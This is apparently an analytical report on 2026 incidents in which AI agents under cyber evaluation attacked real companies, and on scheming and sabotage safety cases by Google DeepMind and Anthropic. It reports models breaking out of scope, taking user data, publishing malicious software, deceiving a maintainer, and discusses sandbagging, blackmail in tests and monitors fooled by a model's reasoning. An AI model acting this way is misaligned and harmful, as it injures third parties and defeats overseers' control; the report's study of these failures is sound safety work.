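Opus 4.7 failed to break into its fictional target, then found a real company with almost the same name. It recognised that the company was real, assumed that the organisers had included it in the test, and took user data from it.

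Mythos 5 planned to publish malicious software in a public registry. It wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then dismissed the concern, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which it took as a sign of staging. Fifteen outside systems installed the software, and Mythos 5 used what it obtained from one of them to enter a security company's database.

The internal research model's target machine shut down partway through the run. The model looked for a replacement and broke into another company's system. When it later recognised that the company was real, it declared the system out of scope and stopped.

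The model that stopped was the newest of the three, and in July Anthropic saw this as reason for cautious optimism. Later experiments weakened that reason. Researchers restarted the run from the point where the model had recognised the company and let it take up to ten more actions. It stopped in only 5.5% of these replays. If every ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would need about 120 actions to reach a 50% chance of having stopped. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

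### From a faulty environment to a faulty model

In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning the environment was more at fault than the models' behaviour. Claude had been told it had no internet access, so it arguably had reason to treat what it found as part of the exercise.

By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. It now identified two faults in the models: biased reasoning, which favoured whatever interpretation let the task continue, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to complete the task. It also regretted using what Claude wrote to make strong claims about what Claude believed.

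The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Researchers gave the information the model had received during the incident, one piece at a time, to separate copies of the model. The copies classified 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly labelled about 1% that way during the incident.

Researchers also edited the transcript to make the internet look more real. At one decision point, this raised the share of replays in which Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45%. If the model had attacked because it falsely believed the target was simulated, weakening that belief should have reduced the attacks. Only an explicit statement that the target was on the public internet stopped the model from using its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated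 alternative in 22% of replays.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, already accepted that the company was real, so further evidence of this made almost no difference. It acted against the company in about 69% of unedited replays and 67% of those with the extra evidence. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and a direct prohibition from the operator cut it to zero.

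These replays have weaknesses. Each begins partway through a run, so the model may be continuing what it was already doing. Other models simulated some of the responses and graded the results. But a separate incident at AISI also points to a problem with Mythos 5 itself.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cyber challenge with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and in ten runs they took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten to Mythos 5, which was used in 43 runs. The other was one of 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to trick the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

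AISI had not sealed the environment, so a broken seal cannot explain this behaviour. A faulty prompt partly explains it, because in some runs the prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But agents also went out of scope in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

Both diagnoses are therefore partly right. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented its own incidents, but it would only have hidden the fault in the model.

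Anthropic found no single cause in Mythos 5's training. Models may learn to assume they are in a simulation because so many of their training tasks are simulated. Another factor was Anthropic's choice between two versions of the model. One had been trained on tasks that rewarded it for accepting that it could not succeed. Anthropic released the other, which staff found more usable and which did only slightly worse on alignment tests. Anthropic now considers this a mistake. The alignment tests had never included a cyber exercise with mixed signs of realism and no permitted solution, so they could not show how much the choice mattered in such a case. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty from the incidents.

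Outside review matters because Anthropic has a stake in how the incidents are explained. The company signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate all four incidents. The agreement set an initial period of eight weeks and gave METR access to confidential information from staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. METR does not appear to have published its findings yet. METR (2026) also reports that an initial scan of its own tests found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

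### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to a cybersecurity benchmark they were working on. Fortune (2026) identifies the benchmark as ExploitGym, while Anthropic identifies it as CyberGym. METR investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which is based on six days that two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent at OpenAI. The investigation concentrates on 7 to 13 July, a period that ended about a week before OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident.

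Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity by the agents on 27 June, but OpenAI's on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. The agents also reached other third parties' systems. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, the company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security.

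### Replicating the incidents in simulation

Anthropic simulated the incidents to test whether newer models would do the same, using an internal tool related to Petri, its auditing tool. In the main scenario, the model could find the flag only by leaving the permitted systems. A run counted as a failure if the model took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Another set of scenarios gave the models coding tasks they could not complete without testing the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them. A third recreated a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face.

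| Model | Severe harm in the cyber challenge | Tried to leave the sandbox | Attacked the simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

As a positive control for the last column, Anthropic ran the same scenario with a version of Opus 4.8 that it had trained to exploit flaws in tasks. This version attacked in 38% of runs.

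Anthropic is cautious about the absolute rates because the auditor model was trying to bring out bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often real users give a model an impossible task with unclear permission. A deeper problem is that the replication is also a simulation. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did serious harm only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

A simulation can help estimate how often a model does harm when it thinks its environment is fake, but it cannot directly measure how often the model would mistake a real environment for a fake one. Suppose a model does harm half the time when it thinks the environment is fake, and never otherwise. It would do harm in 5% of real environments if it mistook 10% of them for simulations, and in 30% if it mistook 60%.

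Mythos 5 called the real internet a simulation, so it is only mildly reassuring when a model misbehaves solely in what it calls a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, advise evaluators to count such misbehaviour as important evidence of misalignment. In their simulations, Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers.

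The choice of scenario can reverse a comparison between models. In OpenAI's test of whether models would cheat by attacking security systems, GPT-5.6 Sol often did and GPT-6 Astra never did. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than Sol in AISI's simulated exercises. A safety case that cited only OpenAI's result for Astra would leave out an important defeater.

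### When a model cannot tell whether a target is real

Researchers paused the transcript and asked Mythos 5 how likely its target was to be real, and the model answered 5%. When they asked why it was continuing given that chance, it lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less.

Even these probabilities are high enough to justify stopping. Let p be the probability that the target is real, B the benefit of the next step if it is not, and H the harm if it is. Continuing makes sense only if:

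(1 − p) × B > p × H

At 5%, the harm would have to be less than 19 times the benefit, and at 1%, less than 99 times. Completing one more step in a practice exercise has very little benefit, especially when the evaluator can rerun it, while breaking into a company can do serious damage.

This rule fails if the model adjusts p to suit its plans, as Mythos 5 seems to have done. It also would not have helped Opus 4.7, which knew its target was real and assumed it had permission. A better instruction is to act only on systems the evaluator has named, and to stop and report if the task seems to require anything else. The model can follow this without deciding whether a system is real. That will matter more as evaluators make their tests more lifelike, because it will be harder for a model to tell from appearances when it has left the test.

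Anthropic tried adding a scope reminder of this kind shortly before harmful actions. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since. The original run lasted almost 1,900 actions, so a rule stated once at the beginning would probably not have been enough. The test software should repeat the rule and block actions that break it.

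The model also needs a way to stop. In one experiment, researchers gave the internal research model a command for ending an impossible task without penalty. They replayed its run from the point where it found that its target was gone, and in every replay it gave up within four turns. In its own incident, the early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that it could not finish, and tried to give up, but the abort command did not work. It tried seven more times and, during the run, broke into a third party's system.

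If a model can easily end a test, it may stop whenever a target looks realistic. Testers may then mistake caution for inability and conclude that a dangerous model is weak. Someone should therefore check each stop and restart the run if the target was in scope.

### A safety case for the test

Evaluators cannot assume that the model is incapable of harm, because that is what a capability test is meant to find out. Nor can they rely on its good behaviour before they have tested it. AISI (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. A safety case for the test could look like this:

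- Claim: the test will not affect any system outside a written list.
  - Sub-claim: the model cannot reach other systems. Evidence: people who did not build the environment try every route out, and try again after each change.
  - Sub-claim: if the model does get out, the run stops before it causes harm. Evidence: drills in which staff trigger the alarm and time the response.
  - Sub-claim: the task has a permitted solution throughout the run. Evidence: a person solves it by the intended route, and the target stays available for longer than the longest run.

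The prompt's statement that there was no internet access was never evidence for the first sub-claim. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection until the July review. Anthropic has since set requirements for outside partners to meet before they test unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

If the third sub-claim holds, the model has less reason to look elsewhere. The internal research model's target was set to shut down after 24 hours, while the runs in these incidents involved up to 34 hours of active work.

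An alarm is not enough to support the second sub-claim if staff can ignore it, as they did at OpenAI in June. The evaluator should commit beforehand to ending a run automatically if the run contacts any system not on the list. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of its alert, but the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier. The alert came from the institute's general security monitoring, which was not designed to watch evaluations. Anthropic now has live monitors that halt a run if the model tests the limits of its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet.

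A monitor's results also depend on whether it sees the model's written reasoning. One of Anthropic's monitors, which checks transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. But removing the reasoning does not always help. The same monitor caught the internal research model only because that model had written about the harm it was causing. Evaluators would do better to run the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and investigate if either run flags something.

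### How much realism a test needs

AISI had good reason to allow internet access, since real attackers have it and an agent that cannot download ordinary tools may look weaker than it is. A developer could then rely on a false inability argument. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models, but admits it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved.

Evaluators can give agents the tools they need without giving them access to outside parties, either by providing copies of the software or by allowing connections only to approved sources. To test what a model tends to do, evaluators should use a full simulation, as in AISI's test of Astra, where a mistake could not hurt anyone. However, the model may recognise the simulation.

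AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI could resume most of its evaluation work by 1 October, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. AISI also now requires a specific justification before it gives an agent internet access. Since most of the work could resume under these limits, many of the tests probably hadn't needed open access. If a test does need a live target, evaluators can ask an organisation for permission first, as security firms do before they try to break into a client's network.

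## Google DeepMind's scheming case and its outside review

Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming for Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. They argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming even if its goals were bad. This is an inability argument, like the template for cyberattacks, except that the potential attacker is the model itself. They did not try to prove that the model had good goals, which is a harder problem.

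In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) praised Google DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit safety case, but concluded that it had important gaps and was not strong enough to justify a high-stakes deployment decision.

### The argument and its tests

The argument has two premises:

- To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
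- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of them.

Stealth is a model's ability to get around oversight unnoticed, and situational awareness is its ability to work out and use relevant details of its deployment. If the first premise is true, a model that lacks either ability is safe with respect to this kind of harm.

Phuong and colleagues justified the high bar for stealth by comparing models with employees. They reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their company, so a model under equally strict oversight would have to be as stealthy as those people to succeed. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists the three threats behind this reasoning: sabotage of code, research and decisions.

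The evidence for the second premise comes from proxy tasks, five for stealth and eleven for situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model works as a customer support agent that could handle more requests by breaking the rules, while a separate system occasionally checks on it. In one test of situational awareness, the model's settings limit its answers to less than the task requires, so it has to notice the limit and change it.

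Phuong and colleagues called Gemini 2.5 Pro "almost certainly incapable" of severe harm through scheming because it did poorly on their tests of situational awareness and stealth. They expected this conclusion to hold for its immediate successors for four months. In November 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro had solved three of the eleven situational awareness tests and one of four stealth tests, with 50 attempts at each. Its scores were broadly similar to those of the Gemini 2.5 models.

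### How the reviewers worked

Six people each spent about one day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. Google DeepMind clarified the top claim before the review began and later had a chance to comment on a draft. Otherwise the reviewers worked from published documents, whereas METR had closer contact with Anthropic when it reviewed the company's risk reports.

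The review team used Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed for writing and examining safety cases. It requires that no credible doubt remain that could change the conclusion. Bloomfield also co-wrote the review, so it is not an independent test of the method.

The work went roughly as follows:

1. Each member read the safety case alone and wrote down doubts, to avoid groupthink.
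2. The team worked out what the top claim covered and which decision it was meant to support.
3. They drew a model of the system, including the people who supervise it, and looked for ways it could lead to severe harm.
4. Two members searched every step of the argument for defeaters. Each took one branch, then criticised the other's work.
5. They judged how strongly the test results supported each claim.
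6. They wrote counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case does not justify its conclusion.

Assurance 2.0 also requires a reason for each inference. Google DeepMind's case attached the test results directly to claims, with no argument explaining why failure on these tasks would mean failure at real sabotage. Feakins and colleagues criticise the cyberattack template for the same omission.

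### What the top claim left open

Phuong and colleagues did not define "severe harm". Another Google DeepMind paper from 2025 described it as harm to humanity on a significant scale and left the exact threshold to society. Barrett and colleagues think the developer has to choose a threshold if nobody else has, because otherwise a reviewer cannot check the claim. They set their own threshold at a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

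It was also unclear which system the claim was about. A deployed model has tools, memory, access rights and monitors, and people can approve or stop its actions. The reviewers drew a system with eleven components and concluded that the tests covered only one, the language model. This conclusion is slightly too harsh, since the tests ran the model as an agent with some supporting software. But that software was built for testing, and the real system may give the model information and access it lacked in the tests.

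Phuong and colleagues were also vague about the setting. They wrote about "internal deployment", which could mean deployment within Google DeepMind or across the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products that billions of people use. A mistake could have very different consequences in a research team's code than in Android's update system.

The top claim in the diagram of the argument was broader still. It did not mention scheming and stated that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The reviewers understood this wording to be deliberate, on the assumption that oversight would stop any severe harm. They found several routes to harm that the argument did not rule out. For example, an engineer might give a coding agent access to live systems, and a colleague might approve a faulty change that later causes a huge outage. The agent would only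 need to be able to write code, and could cause the outage without stealth or situational awareness.

A narrower top claim would answer that example, because it involves no scheming. It is harder to rule out that a scheming model could weaken the company's safety systems during routine work and that a more capable successor could exploit the weakness months later. Tests of what the first model can do alone would not measure this danger.

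The reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had meant it as research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, which would be unfair to a purely exploratory paper. However, the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the safety case. When outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in limited circumstances, Google DeepMind used the safety case's argument to discount the result. It replied that severe harm was very unlikely because the model lacked sufficient stealth and situational awareness, though it still called the approach exploratory.

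### Do accidents refute a claim about scheming?

One sub-claim in the safety case was that people under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. The stated evidence was "threat modelling and examples", but Barrett and colleagues found only a short paragraph that compared models with employees. They offered counter-examples, two in the main text and a third in an appendix:

| Event | Loss | Did anyone conceal their actions? |
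|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | $2 billion or more in the UK alone | No |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | More than $460 million | No |
| Société Générale, 2008 | About €4.9 billion | Yes |

CrowdStrike, a security company, sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. This outage refutes the sub-claim as written. Knight Capital, a trading firm, installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, but its loss cannot refute the sub-claim because it fell below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm.

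The CrowdStrike outage was an accident, so it is weaker evidence about scheming and does not show that an employee could have caused one at will. Still, a single change passed ordinary checks and did enormous damage, although nobody had tried to disguise it. A deliberate fault that looked like an honest mistake might have passed the same checks, so a schemer may need much less than top human-level stealth to cause this kind of harm.

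A long plan is harder to hide than a single harmful change because each step gives someone a chance to notice it. If each change has a 90% chance of passing unnoticed, independently of the others, a series of 20 has only a 12% chance (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). Accidents that involve one bad change are therefore poor evidence about the stealth needed for a long plan.

The Société Générale case is the best of the three counter-examples, though the review barely discusses it. Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank, deliberately hid enormous unauthorised positions from his supervisors for many months. He was under ordinary oversight and was not obviously among the world's most skilled deceivers, so the case directly challenges the comparison with employees.

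Google DeepMind could repair the argument by treating the two kinds of harm separately, using the stealth tests for long plans and tight access limits to prevent catastrophic single changes. But the case would then depend much more openly on oversight. On first reading, the reviewers had found it unclear whether this was an inability argument, because a model only needs stealth if somebody is watching.

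### What the sixteen tests are worth

The reviewers counted the eleven situational awareness tests as about three distinct tests, because nine of them check whether the model realises that it has to change a settings file to finish its task. They therefore found less independent evidence than eleven distinct tests would provide. Benchmark prompts written from one template have the same problem.

The reviewers thought two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported the claim. The customer support test gave less support because a model could fail it through bad planning. The other two were weak evidence against the claim. One of them measures whether a model can influence human decisions, and current models did so undetected 35–56% of the time. The reviewers considered it more a test of persuasion than of stealth, but it resembles one of the three threats the safety case was meant to rule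 out.

A failure caused by bad planning still gives some support to an inability argument, since a model that plans badly is probably a poor schemer. But that support will disappear once planning improves, even if the model gets no better at hiding anything. Developers are working hard to improve planning because customers want it. The same is true of situational awareness, which helps an agent do useful work.

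Phuong and colleagues acknowledged that the model might also have failed the tests on purpose, but the reviewers found no measures to rule this out. The reasoning risks being circular, because a model with situational awareness could recognise the tests and deliberately fail them, which would make it appear to lack that awareness. Training the model on the tasks, as Clymer and colleagues recommend for inability arguments, would have been a useful partial check.

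Barrett and colleagues concluded that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show these abilities in the tests, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in deployment.

Even much better tests of this kind would provide far too little evidence for a critical system. The reviewers note that such systems often have to meet failure probabilities of around one in a billion. By the rule of three, a developer would need about three billion independent trials without a failure to support that figure from testing alone. Engineers in other industries therefore combine tests with evidence about the design, the development process and past operation.

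### Putting a number on confidence

A decision-maker who reads "weak support" may reasonably want a percentage. One way to get one is to estimate a probability for each sub-claim and combine them. If the top claim needs every sub-claim to be true, and the doubts about them are independent, the probabilities multiply:

confidence = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If a safety case needs ten independent sub-claims to be true, and each is held with 95% confidence, confidence in the whole case is about 60%. But doubts about a safety case are rarely independent. With the same ten estimates, overall confidence is 95% if the sub-claims all depend on one assumption, so that they are either all true or all false. It falls to 50% in the worst case, where no two sub-claims can be false at once.

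Multiplying probabilities can also make a safety case look too strong. Google DeepMind's argument requires only that the model lack at least one of two abilities, stealth and situational awareness. Suppose a reviewer is 90% confident that it lacks each one. If the doubts are independent, the chance that it has both is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so the second premise looks 99% certain.

Now suppose that half of each 10% doubt comes from a single 5% chance that the model has both abilities and deliberately failed all the tests. The reviewer is still 90% confident that the model lacks each ability, but the chance that it has both is now 5.3%, about five times the result of multiplying the two doubts.

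The remaining premise is that severe harm requires both abilities. If the reviewer is 70% confident in that premise, and its truth is independent of the test results, the whole argument holds with probability 0.70 × 0.947 = 66%. Perfect tests would raise this only to 70%. A developer in this position should work on the premise before writing more tests.

The 66% is the probability that the argument works, not that the model is safe. If the argument fails, the model may still be harmless, for example because it has no tendency to scheme.

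Barrett and colleagues decided not to publish probabilities because they thought the numbers would be too subjective, the tests overlapped, and the main dispute was whether the tests measured the right thing. Two members did try weighing the evidence and found that this forced them to examine it from different angles, but the results were not directly useful. The team also did not estimate confidence in the whole case, because such an estimate is most useful after reviewers have dealt with the defeaters. They recommend that developers at least identify the weakest parts of their own argument.

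### The dispute with traditional safety engineering

Someone who has to argue that a system is safe tends to look for evidence that it is. The safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, is a well-known example of this confirmation bias. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the safety case had missed the main dangers. Many of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for decades.

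Feakins and colleagues worry that AI developers could produce "paper safety", documents that merely confirm what their authors already believe. They object mainly that AI safety cases start too late. Developers typically argue that a finished model is safe because they tested it and found nothing wrong. In aerospace, engineers begin the argument at the design stage and change the design when they find a hazard.

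An AI developer can make similar choices before training, such as removing material about dangerous weapons from the training data or rejecting a design whose reasoning people cannot read. Feakins and colleagues want the safety case to record such choices and the reasons for them. They also object to separate safety cases for separate stages, such as one for the first phase of training, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another.

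They argue that the long use of safety cases in nuclear power and aviation is no reason to trust AI safety cases if developers leave out the practices behind that reputation. This criticism is fair, although the reputation has a weak basis, since Sujan and colleagues found no measurements showing that safety cases work better than the alternatives.

The comparison with aerospace is limited because an engineer can calculate how a thicker wing will behave, while nobody can reliably predict how a change in training data will affect a model's tendency to deceive. A safety case should still cover the decisions that AI developers can control.

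The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has a different criticism. He thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case is a way to collect evidence about risk throughout development. Their reply describes how safety cases should work, but Greenblatt is concerned about what happens when a company that wants to release a product writes one.

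### Arguing against the safety case

The engineer Nancy Leveson suggests that reviewers should try to show that a system is unsafe. Barrett and colleagues took this approach and wrote three counter-cases against Google DeepMind's argument. In one, they challenge the tests. In another, they challenge the reliance on human oversight, because models can work faster than people and produce more than people can check, and many copies of a model may make the same mistake. Human overseers may also become tired or too trusting.

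The third counter-case is close to Feakins and colleagues' argument that testing a product is not enough without evidence about the organisation that makes it. Developers often update models, so a result for one version may not apply to the next. A model used inside the company might also help write the software that tests its successors. Commercial pressure could lead managers to weaken oversight that the safety case assumes.

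Traditional safety engineers do not all agree on this kind of opposition. Clymer and colleagues suggested that developers review a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the British Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. Counter-cases are more modest, since they only have to show that a particular argument fails to rule out harm, not that harm will occur.

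A reviewer determined to find fault will almost always find some, so a long list of defeaters does not prove that a case is bad. It is more useful to know which defeaters could change the decision. Defining "severe harm" would take Google DeepMind an afternoon, but finding good evidence for the comparison with employees could take years. Someone could also test the reviewers by giving them one safety case with a planted flaw, much as red-teamers use a positive control, and another that experts consider sound.

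Review takes time that developers may not want to spend. This one took four person-months for only one round of comments, and Phuong and colleagues had expected their conclusion to hold for four months. A shorter review could still help, since the reviewers spotted many of the problems when they first read the case. Barrett and colleagues suggest that with closer contact, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information.

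Dissent inside the company is faster, but criticising a colleague's work can be uncomfortable. The reviewers recommend a no-blame culture and want the company, not individual employees, to be the author of the safety case. This would make criticism less personal and clarify who is responsible for the decision. Where details must stay secret, they want the developer to explain what role the hidden evidence plays and show that evidence to trusted reviewers.

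### What Google DeepMind has changed

Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a direct reply to the review. It revised its safety policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), on 17 April 2026, a few days before the review came out. The revision adds a threshold for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it if, without extra safeguards, the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

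Once a model reaches the threshold, Google DeepMind will regularly assess the residual risk, including from high-risk internal uses, which partly addresses the reviewers' concern about internal deployment. The company can accept the risk if its safeguards are good enough or the model is very unlikely to have the harmful tendencies, so it no longer has to rely on inability. But the company requires a full safety case only at higher thresholds, which concern a model's ability to speed up or automate AI research. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the policy, criticises the new threshold as vague and notes that it is unclear which tests would show that a model has reached it.

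Evidence about tendencies will matter more as models gain these abilities. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports noticeably more reasoning related to scheming in Gemini 3 models than in Gemini 2.5. It attributes acts of sabotage in the tests largely to models playing along with scenarios they recognised as fictional, or pursuing a goal so hard that they ignored unstated limits. The second tendency seems to grow stronger as models become more capable, which is a problem for a safety argument that depends on models remaining incapable of scheming.

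Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) lists monitoring and prevention among the model's safeguards, under the heading "AI Control". Its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks also covers evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance, the problem that the reviewers thought the 2025 scheming case had left unresolved.

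## Anthropic's sabotage risk reports

Google DeepMind's scheming case depended on the model lacking certain abilities. In October 2025, Anthropic tried a broader argument that combined limits on a model's abilities with evidence about its behavior, its safeguards and how earlier models had turned out. Anthropic (2025) defines sabotage risk as the risk that a model's own misaligned actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, which excludes deliberate misuse by people. It judged this risk to be "very low, but not completely negligible" for Claude Opus 4, though its staff could not agree on a probability.

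The report was practice for stronger models. Anthropic did not need it to justify releasing Opus 4, which had been public since May and was below the capability threshold at which Anthropic's policy would call for such an argument. Anthropic's introduction to the pilot describes it as an account of the existing level of risk, not an argument for safety, but the report has the parts of a safety case.

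### Three claims that depend on one another

The argument begins with three general claims about Opus 4:

- It is unreliable at complex tasks that need more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- On complex tasks, it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when told to.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one interaction to the next.

Much of the evidence for the first claim came from ordinary use. Opus 4 still made basic arithmetic mistakes and sometimes called software functions that did not exist. To test the second claim, testers gave the model a normal task along with a secret harmful one. When it reasoned in writing, it could not avoid mentioning the secret task. Anthropic had little confidence that it had elicited the model's best performance on these tests.

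The third claim rests mainly on a pre-release audit that used well over a dozen kinds of test and hundreds of hours of human interaction with the model. The auditors found some extreme behaviour, including blackmail, but only in contrived situations. Opus 4 nearly always described openly what it was doing. As a positive control, Anthropic cited two exercises in which similar methods had detected faults planted in models.

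The claims support one another. If a model cannot hide what it is doing, even a modest audit will probably expose a dangerous goal, and modest monitoring will probably catch an attempt to act on it. But if the second claim is false, the evidence for the third becomes much weaker.

### Nine pathways to harm

Anthropic then considered nine ways in which sabotage could prepare the ground for a catastrophe. For each, it estimated how often the model would have to misbehave and how difficult the hardest steps would be. It also rated how much reassurance each kind of evidence gave:

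| Pathway | Actions needed | Reassurance from the model's tendencies | Reassurance from monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing safety research badly in many small ways | Many, simple | Strong | Weak |
| Sabotaging a few important safety experiments | Few, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
| Hiding weaknesses in code for later models to use | Few, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
| Corrupting the training data of later models | Some, moderately complex | Strong | Moderate |
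| Leaking the company's secrets | Few, simple | Moderate | Weak |
| Copying itself to an outside computer | Few, complex | Moderate | Strong |
| Running without permission inside the company | Some, complex | Moderate | Weak |
| Sabotaging research at other AI developers | Varied | Moderate | Moderate |
| Skewing decisions in major governments | Many, moderately complex | Strong | Moderate |

The second column explains much of the third. Suppose a model runs a million sessions a year and turns against its developer in one of every 10,000. Those 100 bad sessions would barely slow safety research, but a single one could be enough to leak a secret. An audit is much better at ruling out frequent misbehaviour than rare misbehaviour, so it gives less reassurance about pathways that need only a few actions.

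The same red-team finding can therefore matter much more for one pathway than for another. The blackmail results barely affected the risk estimate for government decisions, which a model could skew only by acting consistently across many conversations. They mattered more for self-copying. Anthropic could not get the model to attempt self-copying in variants of the blackmail scenario, but it still found the blackmail concerning and judged that the model's tendencies gave only moderate reassurance. It lowered its estimate for this pathway mainly because the task is difficult and someone would probably notice.

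Opus 4 sometimes leaked evidence to outsiders in simulations of extreme wrongdoing, such as executives knowingly letting thousands of people be poisoned. Anthropic then ran a small test with instructions similar to those in its coding tool. The model discovered apparent wrongdoing at a fictional AI developer in 11 scenarios, each run ten times, and never leaked anything.

If all 110 runs were independent, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the leak rate at about 2.7%. If the ten runs of each scenario always came out the same way, the 11 scenarios would be the only independent trials, and the bound would be 24%. Neither bound rules out a rare leak, and Anthropic kept its rating at moderate. It concluded that leaks were the least well-mitigated pathway, though the furthest from direct catastrophe.

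### METR's review of the pilot

For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read the unredacted report, a draft review by Anthropic's internal stress-testing team, sample data from the alignment tests and the evidence behind the company's threshold decision, all of which Anthropic shared.

METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. One was that training had not penalised the model for revealing harmful thoughts in its written reasoning, since such penalties could teach it to hide them. Anthropic first replied that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of the report. A reviewer with only the published version could hardly have discovered this.

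METR's review also had limits. To check for misrepresentation, METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but it had completed only one interview by publication. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much its models had scaled up. Anthropic also had the right to check the review for confidential information before publication, though it made no changes.

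METR agreed that the overall risk was low, and that each of the nine pathways contributed little to it. Its remaining objections were mostly to Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic had argued that a model would need elaborate planning to hide a dangerous motive, and that this planning would show up in the model's written reasoning. METR replied that training could teach a model to leave out such motives by habit, without planning. The model could learn to recognise tests in the same way, which would make the audit less trustworthy than Anthropic claimed. METR considered this unlikely for Opus 4, given its limited abilities and the experience with earlier models.

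METR also found the positive control unconvincing because the planted faults were broad, common and easy to trigger. Catching them is weak evidence that auditors would catch a subtle or rare one. Anthropic had also not explained how it judged the difficulty of two pathways, sabotaging selected experiments and corrupting training data. METR pointed out that current models might already be able to do such things if a company took no precautions.

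### Which later models the conclusion covers

Anthropic wrote the pilot so that it could apply to later models with similar abilities and risks. It listed circumstances that would put the conclusion in doubt, including these:

- A new model improves on Opus 4's reasoning by at least three months of progress at the early-2025 pace.
- A new technique lets a model fail one of the sabotage tests less than half as often as Opus 4 did.
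- A model that has been through an audit attempts something unexpected and egregiously misaligned.
- Models do nearly all the work in some critical area of safety research, and no expert regularly checks it closely.

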